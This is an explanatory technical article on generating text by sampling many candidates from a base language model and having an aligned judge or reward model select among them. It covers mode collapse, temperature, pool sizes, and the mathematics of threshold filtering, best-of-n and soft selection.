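# Using aligned language models to select from base-model samples

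## Why one model samples and another chooses

Selecting from base-model samples divides text generation between two language models. A base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), produces many candidate answers to one request. An aligned model then scores the candidates, and a fixed rule picks from them using the scores. The aligned model began as a base model and was trained further on example answers and people's preferences so that it follows instructions. The reason for using both is that aligned models give good answers but tend to repeat the same one, while base models give varied answers, many of them poor.

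### From base model to aligned model

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete output y is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Sampling means drawing each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different output on each run. Developers make a base model by adjusting the probabilities to fit a very large body of text. This process doesn't specifically train the model to answer questions helpfully. A base model may well follow a question with three more questions, because many web pages do. People therefore phrase their requests to a base model as text to complete. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used openings such as "Here is a metaphor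 about time: time is" and let the model continue.

Alignment usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers, which teaches it to reply in that format. In preference training, they then train it on answers that people or other models have ranked. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Another trains a reward model to give any response a numerical score, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. When people provide the rankings, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are the same network before and after this kind of training.

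A recent base model may have been trained partly on the output of aligned models, so the distinction between the two kinds is less clear than their definitions suggest. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises this possibility for the Llama and Mistral families.

### Mode collapse on a single prompt

A single answer from an aligned model rarely looks wrong, but its repeated answers to the same question can be very similar. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Five of its answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight people at the researchers' institution suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all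 five times, while the eight people named eight different cars.

A mode is a group of outputs that amount to the same answer, and mode collapse is the concentration of a model's repeated outputs on a few modes. *The One-Word Census* (2026) credits a writer called Janus with the earliest description of mode collapse in models tuned on human feedback. Whether it is a fault depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues concede that a user may want the same car recommendation every time, but a user who asks for a die roll wants the number to vary. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four aligned versions for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies from each. The base model's replies were much closer to uniform. The aligned versions favoured 7, and Meta's own Instruct version gave it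 most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a far smaller margin, so alignment seems to have magnified an existing bias.

Models from different developers also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and disputed that description. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other comparisons appeared more rarely still. (The shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors.) Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve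 topics they tried, so the river is an extreme case of a real pattern.

The tail shows that aligned models can produce unusual answers, though they seldom do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger sample of 1.1 million poems from 16 aligned models with public weights. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, yet each also rhymed thousands of distinct words across its poems.

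Fortier and colleagues tracked the narrowing across successive stages of alignment. At each stage they sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, average similarity was already 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised it to 0.80, and the final reinforcement learning barely changed it. *The One-Word Census* likewise places most of the convergence at the fine-tuning stage. A base model's variety also depends partly on its prompt. When Fortier and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a plain sentence to complete, it compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

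### The trade-off in numbers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in a pilot for BACo, their method for switching between a base and an aligned model mid-answer (*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*). They took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and drew ten outputs per prompt from each of the two Llama models.

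| Model | Distinct clusters among ten outputs | Mean reward per output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The cluster count follows a procedure from NoveltyBench. Two outputs belong in the same cluster if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as new. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by this standard and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. To sort a batch, their program compares each new output with one random member of every existing cluster, puts it in the first cluster that matches, and opens a new cluster if none does. The paper's main text gives the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79%, but an appendix gives 71%.

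A more serious limitation is that the count doesn't measure quality. Ten unrelated pieces of rubbish would make ten clusters. In NoveltyBench's results, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had the highest count of the twenty models tested, 6.74 out of ten, while GPT-4o averaged only 2.88. Zhang and colleagues also computed a combined measure that credits each new cluster with the quality of its text, and on that measure Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Some of the base model's 8.13 clusters are surely text that no user would want.

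The reward figures come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model much larger than either Llama. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues convert its raw scores into whole numbers from 1 to 10, calibrated against GPT-4's quality ratings. Wang and colleagues follow that protocol, and both of their averages fall within that range. If the base model's 1.28 is on that scale, very different pools of outputs could produce it. For example, 28% of the outputs could score 2 and the rest 1, or about 3% could score 10 and the rest 1 (these are illustrative calculations, not results from either paper). A selector that drew enough samples would do well with the second pool but would find nothing worth choosing in the first.

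The pair is also old and small: Llama 3 dates from 2024, and these models have 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models within a family often vary less than smaller ones, so the gap between a current base model and its aligned version could be quite different. Enough other work has found a difference in the same direction to trust that result, but the exact ratios (about three to one in clusters, six to one in reward) are specific to these two models under these settings.

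### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks where to go in the US for a summer trip, an example from Wang and colleagues. The pipeline first recasts the request as a text for the base model to complete, perhaps the opening of a travel column. It then samples the base model several times, independently and from the same prompt, to form a pool of candidates. An aligned model acts as judge, scoring each candidate separately given the request. A reward model can also do this. A selection rule then uses the scores to choose from the pool. The pool and scores below are invented for illustration.

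| Candidate | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| The Grand Canyon, with advice about the heat | 8 |
| The Grand Canyon, in two plain sentences | 7 |
| Acadia National Park in Maine | 7 |
| A lake town in Minnesota with a boat hire and one good diner | 5 |
| A drift into a forum thread about air fares | 2 |
| Lisbon | 1 |

The simplest rule, best-of-n, returns the candidate with the highest score, here the first account of the Grand Canyon. A threshold filter keeps every candidate that scores at or above a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 7, it keeps three of the six candidates, an acceptance rate of one half, but those three include only two destinations. With a cut-off of 5, it also keeps the lake town. Coverage is the number of acceptable modes with at least one surviving candidate. If the lake town is an acceptable answer, as it seems to be, coverage falls from three to two when the cut-off rises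 from 5 to 7.

A pipeline like this can produce one suggestion or several, and variety means something different in each case. When someone planning a holiday wants one suggestion, variety shows only across repeated runs or many users. A pipeline that recommends the Grand Canyon to everyone has collapsed, even if each reply is good. When someone wants a shortlist from one run, a second Grand Canyon entry wastes a place, and a rule that considers each score separately cannot detect the duplicate.

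### What remains in doubt

The lake town answer may have scored 5 because it is thinner than the others, or because it does not resemble what aligned models usually say about summer holidays. In the second case, the judge has reintroduced the preferences that made the aligned model's own answers repetitive, and the user has generated a large pool only to get what the aligned model would have written anyway. It is not yet known whether this happens, or how much variety a stricter filter would remove even if the judge had no such bias. Nobody has published an experiment that runs a base-model pool through an aligned judge and compares the surviving answers with the aligned model's own samples on the same prompts. The available evidence concerns judges and pools separately.

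A model can have narrow output without being a narrow judge, even though the same weights are used for both. When a model writes, its possible answers compete because their probabilities must sum to one. If the Grand Canyon has a probability of 90%, all other answers share the remaining 10%. Scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a judge can give an 8 to the Grand Canyon, Acadia and fifty other places. An aligned model that would almost never write "Acadia" could still rate it highly when asked to judge it.

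A judge may still favor the same narrow range of answers as the aligned model. Judges learn from the same kind of preference data that shaped the aligned model's writing, and if a reward model was used in training, its scores helped narrow that model's output. Even if the Grand Canyon scores only slightly higher than other answers, repeated training towards the higher score can make the model give that answer almost every time. Best-of-n has a similar effect because it discards an answer that scores a tenth of a point lower, while a threshold filter would keep both answers.

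Jiang and colleagues give a reason to expect selection errors where they would do the most harm. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended queries, with 25 people assessing each item, and compared them with ratings from language models, reward models and prompted judges. The machine ratings matched the human ones less well when answers were similar in overall quality but people disagreed about them, as they probably would about a good holiday in Minnesota.

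## What the base model puts into the pool

A judge can only choose among the answers the base model has sampled. If every candidate is unusable, even a perfect judge must return one of them or nothing. The pool depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, and a change to either that removes bad answers often removes unusual good ones too.

### Getting an answer out of a base model

The travel-column opening in the earlier example is a completion frame, which is text for the base model to continue. A few-shot prompt puts several finished examples before an unfinished one to show the model what sort of text should follow. For metaphors, Fortier and colleagues used three one-line examples, the first of which was "Life is a journey with no final destination", followed by an unfinished line such as "time is". West and Potts gave their base models no examples, but they note that instructions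 for a base model often need to be worded as context rather than as commands.

Even with a good frame, the output can go wrong. The text a base model learned from rarely stops where an answer should, so after recommending Acadia, the model may continue with next week's column or a reader's letter. It may drift off the subject, like the candidate about air fares in the earlier pool. It may stop too soon, since base models learn to predict where documents end, and some documents are only a headline and one sentence. It may also loop, because once a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy becomes more likely. Sampling settings that favour the most probable tokens make this worse.

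Simple programs can catch many of these faults before the judge reads anything. Fortier and colleagues limited each base-model metaphor to 30 tokens. West and Potts discarded replies that weren't valid numbers (a small fraction for every model), and for poetry they kept sampling until each model had produced 20 poems of exactly four lines. The 70-billion-parameter models were much better at keeping to four lines than the 8-billion ones, so the poetry analysis covers only the larger models. The judge is still needed for faults that a length check can't detect, such as placing Lisbon in the US.

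The remaining completions can be strange in good and bad ways. Completions about nostalgia from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B included "a form of schizophrenia" and "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother". Fortier and colleagues found plain completions messier than few-shot ones, and their program could not always identify the comparison being made. They interpreted the messiness as a sign of diversity. Some of it surely is, but garbled completions also differ from one another.

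### Tasks that reward unpredictability

The random-integer test described earlier was the simplest of West and Potts's tasks. They ran their number and game experiments on Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they compared the base model with Meta's Instruct version and three versions from successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly published alignment recipe.

Aligned models sometimes spread their answers more evenly than base models. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one reply, all the models came closer to using each number equally often, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tülu versions were more even than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, but the aligned models' sequences most often contained none. An aligned model can therefore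 spread out its answers when it sees the earlier ones, but it can't see them when the samples in a pool are generated independently.

Two games penalized predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model's losses exceeded its wins by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 for the version given only Tülu's supervised fine-tuning and 50 for Llama-Instruct. The gap between the base and aligned versions was larger in hide and seek, where the program searched the model's most probable hiding place. Random hiding would give wins minus losses of about +71 points. The base model scored +51, the supervised Tülu version +6, and the other three aligned versions between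 −30 and −38. The base models did best at both sizes in both games but fell well short of random play. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability near one half, whereas an unexploitable player would give each move one third.

The poetry test is closer to what a selection pipeline would do, because West and Potts looked for the best poem rather than the average one. They took five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models on each of four topics, and people compared random pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A base-model poem won on originality for every topic, but none won on pleasantness. The base model's poems also had the worst median rank for overall preference, 10.5 out of 15, though one of them was the most preferred poem on its topic. A selector needs occasional winners like this, even if the average is poor, but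 the evidence here comes from only five base-model poems per topic.

Scale may make the base model's samples less varied. In the single-integer test, every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, strayed further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

### Convergence before alignment

Fortier and colleagues argue that pretraining creates most of the sameness and that alignment reveals and amplifies it. Their first evidence is that the assistant-style opening that narrowed Llama 3.1 8B's metaphors did the same to two other base models. With that opening, Olmo 3 7B compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. Time is again an extreme topic, since for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, the most common comparison appeared in 16% to 56% of a model's answers.

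They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the test topics or used the comparisons under study. This model still clearly favoured one comparison on four of the five topics. Adding one training example that used the favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%. One example using the sixth most common comparison left that comparison's share at 12% or less, and one describing time as a sandwich had no effect. Fortier and colleagues had to repeat an implausible time metaphor five to seven times before the model started using it.

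This is good evidence that the base model has preferences before it is aligned, but weaker evidence about where they come from. If the pretraining text included output from aligned models, the assistant-style opening may prompt the base model to imitate them. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text, but they suggest this explanation for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others.

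For anyone building a pool, the choice of examples matters at least as much as the origin of the favourites. Fortier and colleagues changed the three metaphors in the few-shot prompt and counted what the model then compared time to:

| Comparisons used in the examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: rollercoaster, drug, storm | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Mixed: journey, garden, microwave | 64% | 15% | 21% |
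| Less conventional: library, garden, kettle | 27% | 2% | 71% |

The "anything else" in the last row covered 26 different comparisons. None of the objects in the examples became a common choice, so the model wasn't copying them. It seems to have matched how conventional they were. Changing three lines of the prompt can make a base pool nearly as narrow as an aligned one or several times wider.

Which model is the better source depends on the quality of its outputs as well as their range. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could score higher than base models on measures of diversity that took quality into account. Selection changes that comparison because a pipeline can discard bad outputs and keep sampling, though it uses compute to generate each output it discards.

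### What temperature adds and what it breaks

Temperature is the usual control for making samples more varied. At temperature T, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution. They also lift every improbable token, and a vocabulary holds a great many of those. Suppose one favourite token has a probability of 90%, nine good alternatives have 1% each, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 1%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is exact apart from rounding:

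| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives together | Unsuitable tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2.0 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

A small increase nearly doubles the share of good alternatives. A large one leaves them with less than they started with.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in 14 models and describes it as two failures of calibration. A model is order-calibrated if it gives every valid next token at least as much probability as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. My invented distribution would be order-calibrated but not shape-calibrated.

 

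Ranking tokens by probability also fails to separate good continuations from bad ones when the task is open-ended. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for a short story, started it with "In", and tried continuations from far down the model's ranking. The token ranked 507th turned the opening into "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which led to a story that their judge model scored 10 out of 10. The 508th put a Chinese word into an English sentence, and the story scored 5. The token ranked 10,002nd led to another 10. Common sampling rules discard every token below some point in the ranking. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Any such rule that drops the 508th token also drops everything ranked below it, including the token at 10,002.

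To estimate the loss, Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled the first two tokens only from those they had labelled valid, then let generation run normally. When they required at least 80% of outputs to be valid, average diversity in meaning was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 with no filtering. The spread around each average was about 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. They also ran their main temperature tests on aligned models, and they do not settle which stage of training causes the miscalibration.

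West and Potts's results suggest that raising the temperature can't make an aligned model behave like a base model. They raised the temperature of the aligned 8-billion-parameter models until the next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The integers these models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the added probability went to outputs that weren't valid integers.

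Errors also accumulate with length. If each token in a 100-token answer has a 99% chance of being sound, and one bad token spoils the whole answer, 37% of answers survive. At 97% per token, 5% survive, and at 95%, 0.6% do. These figures overstate the problem for real text, since a model can recover from an odd word. A judge that reads finished answers can keep the "Inebriated" story whatever its rank, so a selection pipeline can use looser sampling than a system that shows users its first draft, though it will have to reject more candidates.

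### How many samples are enough

Let a be the probability that a single sample is acceptable. If the samples are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − a)^N, so the chance of at least one acceptable candidate is

1 − (1 − a)^N

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula with fairly comfortable examples, such as a 97% chance from ten samples when a is 30%. Lower rates need much larger pools:

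| Chance that one sample is acceptable | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a is the fraction of base-model samples that are acceptable, a 95% chance of drawing at least one takes roughly 3/a samples, which is about 150 when a is 2% and 30,000 when it is 0.01%. Finding several different acceptable answers takes more.

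An average value of *a* can overstate the chance of success. Suppose a prompt frame works for half of all requests, with *a* at 4%, and never works for the rest. The average is 2%, but 100 samples succeed for only 49% of requests, compared with 87% if *a* were 2% for every request. If a second frame works equally well for exactly the requests where the first one fails, splitting the 100 samples evenly between the two raises the figure to 87%. Using several frames therefore helps guard against choosing the wrong one, without requiring more samples.

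The formula also doesn't account for how much the acceptable candidates differ. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that a larger N improves the final answer only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable. An aligned model's answers may almost all be acceptable but too similar for selection to help much.

That may have happened in a best-of-16 test that Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal report in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They trained a small classifier to tell GPT-5.1's demonstration answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an aligned OpenAI model, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length. For each of 400 prompts and each of two audiences, adults and children, the classifier scored 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers. Another model then compared the top scorer with one of the other 15, chosen at random.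 The top scorer won 383 comparisons, lost 275 and tied 142, a win rate of 58.2% excluding ties.

Wiliński and colleagues looked through the candidates, found limited diversity, and suggest that this restricted the gain. This is plausible, but they also raise another explanation. The classifier had learned to distinguish one model's answers from another's, which is a different skill from ranking 16 answers by the same model. The test can't separate the two explanations, but running the same classifier on a more varied pool would help.

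Base models are more likely to hit the opposite limit, where a is close to zero. If a small model hasn't learned a fact, or almost never produces a coherent long argument, a pool of any practical size will probably contain no good answer. *Best-of-Better-N* addresses this limit by retrieving high-reward examples relevant to the user's query and adding them to the prompt before sampling, so that the model samples from a better distribution of answers. Raising a from 0.01% to 2% would increase the chance of finding a good answer among 100 samples from 1% to 87%.

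Retrieved examples could also narrow the pool. In Fortier and colleagues' work, three familiar metaphors for time strongly pushed the outputs towards comparing time to a river. If the highest-reward examples are also the most conventional, the extra acceptable candidates may mostly repeat the same familiar ideas. Choosing good but less conventional examples might avoid this, as metaphors comparing time to a library, a garden and a kettle did.

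## Selection rules and the outputs each one produces

After the judge scores the pool, a selection rule picks the answer the user receives. For a given prompt, the base model gives answer y with probability p(y), and the whole pipeline returns y with probability q(y). A selection rule produces q(y) by multiplying p(y) by a weight that depends on the scores, so the pipeline can't return an answer the base model never gives.

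The usual measure of how far a rule has moved the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence of the pipeline's output distribution from the base model's is the average, over the pipeline's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

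A prompt with only three possible answers is enough to show how the rules differ. The numbers below are invented, and the results are calculated from them, not found by experiment.

| Answer | Base probability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 1 |
| Usual good answer | 30% | 3 |
| Unusual good answer | 10% | 2.9 |

The base model gives the usual good answer three times as often as the unusual one, and the judge scores the two almost equally.

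### Threshold filter

Let r(y) be the judge's score for answer y, and A the acceptance rate. After a threshold filter, each answer that reaches the cut-off has probability

q(y) = p(y) / A

and every other answer has probability zero. With a cut-off of 2.5, both good answers pass, so A is 0.4. The usual answer makes up 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the output and the unusual one 25%, still three to one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a version that keeps sampling until one answer passes. It takes 1/A samples on average, which is 2.5 here but 50 if only 2% of samples are acceptable. Since the filter raises every acceptable answer's probability by the same factor, the divergence is log(1/A), or 0.92 in the example. They also give a way to estimate the divergence without knowing A. If the first acceptable answer is sample number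 M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) averages log(1/A) over many runs.

With a fixed pool of eight samples, by contrast, the filter returns nothing in 0.6^8 = 1.7% of runs.

The filter's output distribution is the closest to the base model of all distributions that contain only acceptable answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) uses this fact to define an ideal target for training models on problems with checkable answers. For any distribution q that contains only acceptable answers, the divergence from the base model is log(1/A) plus the divergence of q from the filter's output. The second term can't be negative and is zero only when q is the filter's output, so any other way of returning only acceptable answers distorts their proportions.

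Real modes contain many different texts, some of which pass while others fail. Let P(m) be the base model's probability of producing something in mode m, and a(m) the fraction of that mode's texts that pass. The mode's share after filtering is

Q(m) = P(m) × a(m) / A

After filtering, the ratio between two modes is their ratio in the base model multiplied by the ratio of their pass rates. If both pass equally often, filtering leaves their relative shares unchanged, even when it rejects most of the pool. If 80% of the usual mode's texts pass but only 40% of the unusual mode's do, a three-to-one ratio between them becomes six to one. Drawing more samples doesn't widen that ratio further.

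A filter that passes every kind of output at the same rate preserves the pool's mix, whether narrow or broad. If conventional few-shot examples have led to a pool in which 82% of the metaphors for time are rivers, that share will still be 82% after filtering.

### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, let F(s) be the probability that a single base-model sample scores s or less, and F⁻(s) the probability that it scores strictly less than s. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the winner, assuming that no two answers tie:

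q(y) = F(r(y))^n − F⁻(r(y))^n

The first term is the chance that all n samples score no higher than y. Subtracting the chance that they all score lower leaves the cases where y is the best answer in the pool. For eight samples from the example, this gives:

- Poor answer: 0.6^8 = 1.7%
- Unusual good answer: 0.7^8 − 0.6^8 = 4.1%
- Usual good answer: 1 − 0.7^8 = 94.2%

The unusual answer appears at least once in 57% of pools of eight, but best-of-8 rarely returns it. It does so only if the pool contains no copy of the usual answer. That is true of 5.8% of pools, and some of those contain only poor answers.

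Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, because selection can at most double the better output's probability. The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when n is small compared with the number of samples needed to see the same output twice. This is usually the case for long answers, whose exact wording is unlikely to recur, but not for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose on "What is the capital of France?" with as few as 20 samples. In the three-answer example, best-of-8 has a divergence of 0.98, compared with a bound of 1.20.

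### Soft selection

Soft selection gives higher-scoring answers more weight without always choosing the highest. Its target distribution is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The setting β controls how much the scores count. A large β leaves the output close to the base model's, while a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer.

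Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a practical substitute, which draws n samples, scores them, and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β goes to zero with n fixed, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with β fixed, it approaches the target distribution. When scores run from 0 to 1, the divergence between the target distribution and the one this method samples from is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Rescaling the example's scores to that range turns β = 1 into β = 0.5, and the bound is then 0.17 for eight samples and 0.014 for 100. At a rescaled β of 0.1, the bound for 100 samples is about 55, which is too large to be useful. Selection with a small β needs a large pool because the top-scoring answer has to appear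 in the pool before the rule can favour it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same weighting to pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, which are large enough to calculate the average quality and divergence under many values of β without sampling again.

At β = 1, the three weights in the example are 0.6 × e^1 = 1.63 for the poor answer, 0.3 × e^3 = 6.03 for the usual one and 0.1 × e^2.9 = 1.82 for the unusual one. Dividing by their total gives the fourth row of this table:

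| Rule | Usual | Unusual | Poor | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Threshold filter, cut-off 2.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Best-of-8 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Soft selection, β = 1 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 0.39 |
| Soft selection, β = 0.5 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 0.78 |

The soft-selection rows assume a very large pool. At β = 1, too many poor answers get through for most uses. At β = 0.5, nearly as few poor answers get through as with best-of-8, and the unusual answer appears about five times as often.

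### How a tenth of a point can remove a mode

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Changing the unusual answer's score from 2.9 to 2.999, or to 1.1, leaves the best-of-8 result the same, because the answer still ranks between the other two. Best-of-8 therefore nearly removes the answer even at 2.9, when its score is close to the top one. Soft selection and the threshold filter also depend on the score's value. If the score fell to 1.1, soft selection at β = 1 would cut the answer's share from 19% to 4%, and the threshold filter would reject it.

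Rounding the scores can undo most of this loss. If the judge gives only whole numbers and both good answers score 3, best-of-8 picks at random among the tied candidates. It still returns the poor answer 1.7% of the time, but it now returns the usual answer 74% of the time and the unusual one 25%. Finer scores give best-of-n more differences to select on, whether or not they reflect real differences in quality.

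The example also assumes that every copy of the unusual answer scores slightly lower than every copy of the usual one. Real answers vary in how well they are written, so the scores of two modes often overlap, and a well-written unusual answer can beat a clumsy usual one. Suppose instead that the usual mode's scores are spread evenly from 2.5 to 3.5, the unusual mode's from 2.4 to 3.4, and every poor answer scores below 2.4. The average gap is still a tenth of a point, but best-of-8 now returns the unusual mode 19% of the time.

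How much best-of-n narrows the output therefore depends on the score gap between modes relative to the spread of scores within each mode. A small but consistent preference narrows it more than a larger preference that is small relative to that spread. Even when the modes' scores overlap, the unusual mode is less likely to be selected as n grows, because larger pools contain more usual answers in the top tenth of a point, which no unusual answer can reach.

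### The connection with reward training

Soft selection has the same formula as the ideal result of a common form of alignment training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an imperfect reward model has weaknesses that training can exploit, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the resulting objective, which in the notation used here is to choose q so as to maximise

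E_q[r(y)] − β × D(q‖p)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the penalty, and β sets its strength. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Call the soft-selection distribution q*. The objective can be rewritten as

β × log Z − β × D(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*. The best possible model under this objective therefore produces answers with the same probabilities as soft selection.

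*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models (a common type of image generator), writes out what this means for two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities is

q(y₁)/q(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

In the example, the usual answer starts out three times as likely as the unusual one, and its score is a tenth of a point higher. That difference raises the ratio to 3.3 at β = 1, 8.2 at β = 0.1, and about 445 at β = 0.02, so it has little effect unless the penalty β is weak.

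The equivalence does not imply that selection must reproduce the aligned model, because p differs between the two methods. In training, p is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, whose answers are already quite similar to one another, while in the selection pipeline p is the base model. Even with the same reward model and β, the two methods therefore produce different distributions.

Real training also only approximates the ideal, and Kruszewski and colleagues argue that much of the lost diversity comes from the approximation. They consider the case where a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. Soft selection multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it preserves the correct answers' relative shares at any β, and as β approaches zero it becomes a threshold filter that keeps only correct answers. The target therefore includes every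 correct answer the base model could give. But the usual training objective measures the gap to that target by averaging over the trained model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model relatively little for omitting an answer.

In the three-answer example, suppose a trained model should match the filtered split of 75% and 25% but gives only the usual answer. Its divergence from the target in the usual direction is log(1/0.75), or 0.29. In the other direction, which averages over the target's answers, the divergence is infinite because the target includes an answer that the model never gives. Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of measures that runs between these two. They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Settings closer to the second direction gave the highest chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, but somewhat lowered the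 success rate of a single attempt.

Filtering samples directly avoids this source of loss because there is no second model to fit. However, it requires multiple samples for every request, while a trained model needs only one.

### Why best-of-n looks nearly optimal

If best-of-n can discard a good answer over a tenth of a point, its strong reputation needs explaining. Much of the theoretical case comes from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They start by writing best-of-n as another reweighting of the base model. When scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the formula becomes

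q(y) = n × F(r(y))^(n−1) × p(y)

The weight depends on F(r(y)), the answer's percentile among base-model samples. Since F^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) × log F), best-of-n is soft selection with log F in place of the judge's score and β set to 1/(n − 1). Replacing scores with percentiles discards the size of the gaps between scores. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a closely related quantity the calibrated reward, and note that reward training on its logarithm recovers the objective used to train a model to imitate best-of-n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also compares the two formulas to establish when they describe the same distribution.

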